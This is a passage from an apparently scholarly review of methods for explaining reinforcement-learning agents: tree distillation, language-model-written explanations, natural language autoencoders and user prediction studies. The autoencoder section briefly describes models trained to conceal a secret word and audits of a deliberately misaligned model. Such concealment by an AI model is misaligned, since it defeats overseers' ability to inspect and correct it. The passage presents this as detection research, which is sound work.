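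Often, though, the tree only imitates the network, which still chooses the agent's actions. Researchers then report fidelity, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. High fidelity doesn't guarantee the right explanation. A tree that turns towards the demon would have 95% fidelity to the medikit-avoiding network in its training states, but its simple, plausible explanation would be wrong. Fidelity doesn't guarantee similar performance either. In the moon-landing game, a tree agreed with a DQN network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward, while a logistic regression model agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4%. A few disagreements at critical moments can evidently matter more than many at other times.

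Replacing the network with the tree removes this problem but may reduce performance. Kohler and colleagues' programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games, but failed to control two simulated walking robots.

Trees can also be too large to understand. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distinguish the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. A big tree may need only a few checks for each action but still take hours to read. They rewrote policies as plain step-by-step programs and used running time and file size to estimate the two kinds of effort. Across roughly 40,000 policies, no type offered the best balance between interpretability and performance on every task. These measurements are easy to make and give similar results to earlier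 user studies, but they measure only the length of the calculation, so the Ms. Pac-Man rule about feature 13 would score well on both running time and file size.

### Explanations written by language models

Most people would rather read a sentence than a decision tree, and a language model can write that sentence. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tests what information the model needs to explain an agent's actions. In its simulated rescue mission, an engineer clears rubble that may be hiding victims. The researchers scripted the engineer's behaviour so they knew the true reason for every move. One version clears rubble as soon as it finds any, while another explores every room first. In some states both versions make the same move, much as the two Doom policies do.

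For each such state, GPT-4 received either the relevant path from a decision tree that imitated the agent, or examples of the agent's states and actions, or neither. An expert then checked whether its explanation identified the right strategy, using 20 samples for each result:

| Information given to GPT-4 | Agent that clears rubble first | Agent that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Path from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
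| Examples of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to explain the agent's actions as clearing rubble, presumably because a sensible rescuer would do that. Its explanations were often right when the agent behaved that way and always wrong when it didn't. The middle row is close to a direct test of the objection that descriptions don't explain decisions. The examples contained the states and actions in readable form, but GPT-4 still didn't identify the rule connecting them.

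The explanations based on the tree had errors too. When the exploring agent was heading to a distant room, they were right about its strategy in 90% of cases but about its exact destination in only 25%. The tree imitates the agent, and any mistakes in the imitation can carry over into the explanation.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's overall behaviour. The agents had to complete tasks such as fetching a key and unlocking a door. Hand-written rules turned each observation and action into an English caption, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised the captions from 50 games for each agent. The agents did not use the captions to choose their actions.

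Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and judged the points in each summary. The average score was 0.819, where 1 means a student agreed with every point and a partial match counts as half. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it often "checks for walls". But agreement from people who watched the same behaviour shows only that a summary is plausible, because neither they nor GPT-4 Turbo could observe the agent's reasons.

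Accuracy figures for these systems can be misleading. *TalkToAgent* uses language models to choose an explanation method, run it and describe the result. With GPT-4.1, it chose the right type of method for 96.6 to 97.5% of 90 test questions. These percentages don't measure whether the final explanations were true, which Kim and colleagues assessed only by discussing examples.

### Putting internal vectors into words

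If the policy is a language model, researchers can also try to translate its internal vectors into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the leading method, the natural language autoencoder. The standard check on its translations is the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original vector h and the vector ĥ rebuilt from the English.

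Even when the error is small, the text may merely restate what the model was reading. This is a particular worry for description-based policies, because the translation might only paraphrase the state description. The translating model even starts its training on summaries of the preceding text, as Šekrst and Geld describe.

Researchers have tested this in models with a known secret. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three copies of one model each learned to conceal a different word. When the copies read the same text, their vectors produced three different translations, so the differences can't have come from the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates the difference between a retrained model's vectors and the original's. This method recovered the secret word for most models of this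 kind. On the harder task of detecting broadly harmful behaviour after retraining, it did worse than the best existing methods but better than one without access to the model's internals.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers translated vectors that Qwen3-8B produced while reading English essays. They then asked the same model about facts that were only implicit in the essays, such as the writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when given translations of four to eight vectors than when given the essay itself. The vectors evidently contained information that the model didn't use when it answered from the essay.

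The translations may still include things that weren't in the vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the translating model starts as a copy of the model it describes, so both have the same background knowledge. A plausible phrase may therefore come from the translator's assumptions. Strange phrases are also hard to judge. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a translation that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The translation is probably wrong, but nobody has an independent list of the vector's contents to check it against.

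Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI investigators with access to translations did better than those using other methods at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But a useful clue can come from information that doesn't affect a particular action. To test whether the information affects an action, a researcher could edit the English, rebuild the vector from the edited version, put it back into the model and see whether the action changes. The effect may be small, since swapping vectors in the experiments of Okcu and colleagues changed the agent's move in at most about a fifth of cases.

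### Predicting the next action

All these additions are supposed to help people understand the agent. One way to test whether they do is to ask people to predict the agent's next action, then compare their predictions with what it does. A control group, or an earlier round of questions without explanations, shows how many predictions would have been right anyway.

People can pass this test without knowing the agent's reasons. In the rescue mission, GPT-4 used examples of an agent's behaviour on a fixed route to correctly predict its next move 65% of the time, but never gave a correct reason for the move. It had detected that the agent went north and south. Recognising a habit like this is useful, but it may not help predict the agent's moves in a new level.

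In a study from the same research, 29 people watched the agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. When GPT-4 had based the explanation on the decision tree, the odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation, the tree path in stock phrases, or an explanation based on examples of states and actions. The main text and the appendix assign these figures to different comparisons. Odds four times as high would raise a score of 40% to about 73%. GPT-4's tree-based explanations did about as well as ones written by an expert.

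Everyone first made predictions without an explanation, so part of the improvement after they saw one may come from a second look at the same situation. That can't explain the advantage of GPT-4's explanations over the others. The tree path written in stock phrases contained the same rule as GPT-4's version, yet people predicted less accurately from it, so a rule that people can follow in principle may still need good wording.

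People made much worse predictions with the explanations based on states and actions than with the tree-based ones, but liked both about equally. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. People also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

Admoni and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested 192 participants on the agents that fetch a key and unlock a door. Each person compared a written summary of one agent with a video of selected moments, and about 76% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. They then used either text or video summaries to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Neither format led to significantly more correct answers on any of the three questions, though people with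 the text were significantly more confident on the question about a short-sighted agent.

One participant, who had noticed the agent turning at odd corners, wrote that the text "explains why". The language model's input was only captions and actions, so the reason it gave was a guess. These results are consistent with the worry that fluent explanations persuade people without making their judgments more accurate, although both studies measured preference or confidence, not trust in the agent.

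Two other studies asked about trust. In one, Kohler and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods. The tree programs, which were written in Python, got the highest ratings for trust and interpretability. The practitioners didn't have to predict anything, so their ratings may reflect their familiarity with Python.

*ReShap* gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four sets of feature values, asked which action the tree would choose, and then asked how much they trusted it. The paper concludes that its method preserves comprehension and trust. But a correct answer shows only that someone can follow the tree, which may choose a different action from the network it imitates. The questions may also belong to another version of the tree, because their feature values run into the thousands while the thresholds in the published example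 are all below 21.

None of these studies tested state descriptions. Participants received explanations, summaries, videos or rules, and no participant had to predict an agent's action from the text that the agent acted on. The study by Admoni and colleagues comes closest, because its summaries came from captions of the agent's observations, but neither the participants nor the agents read those captions.
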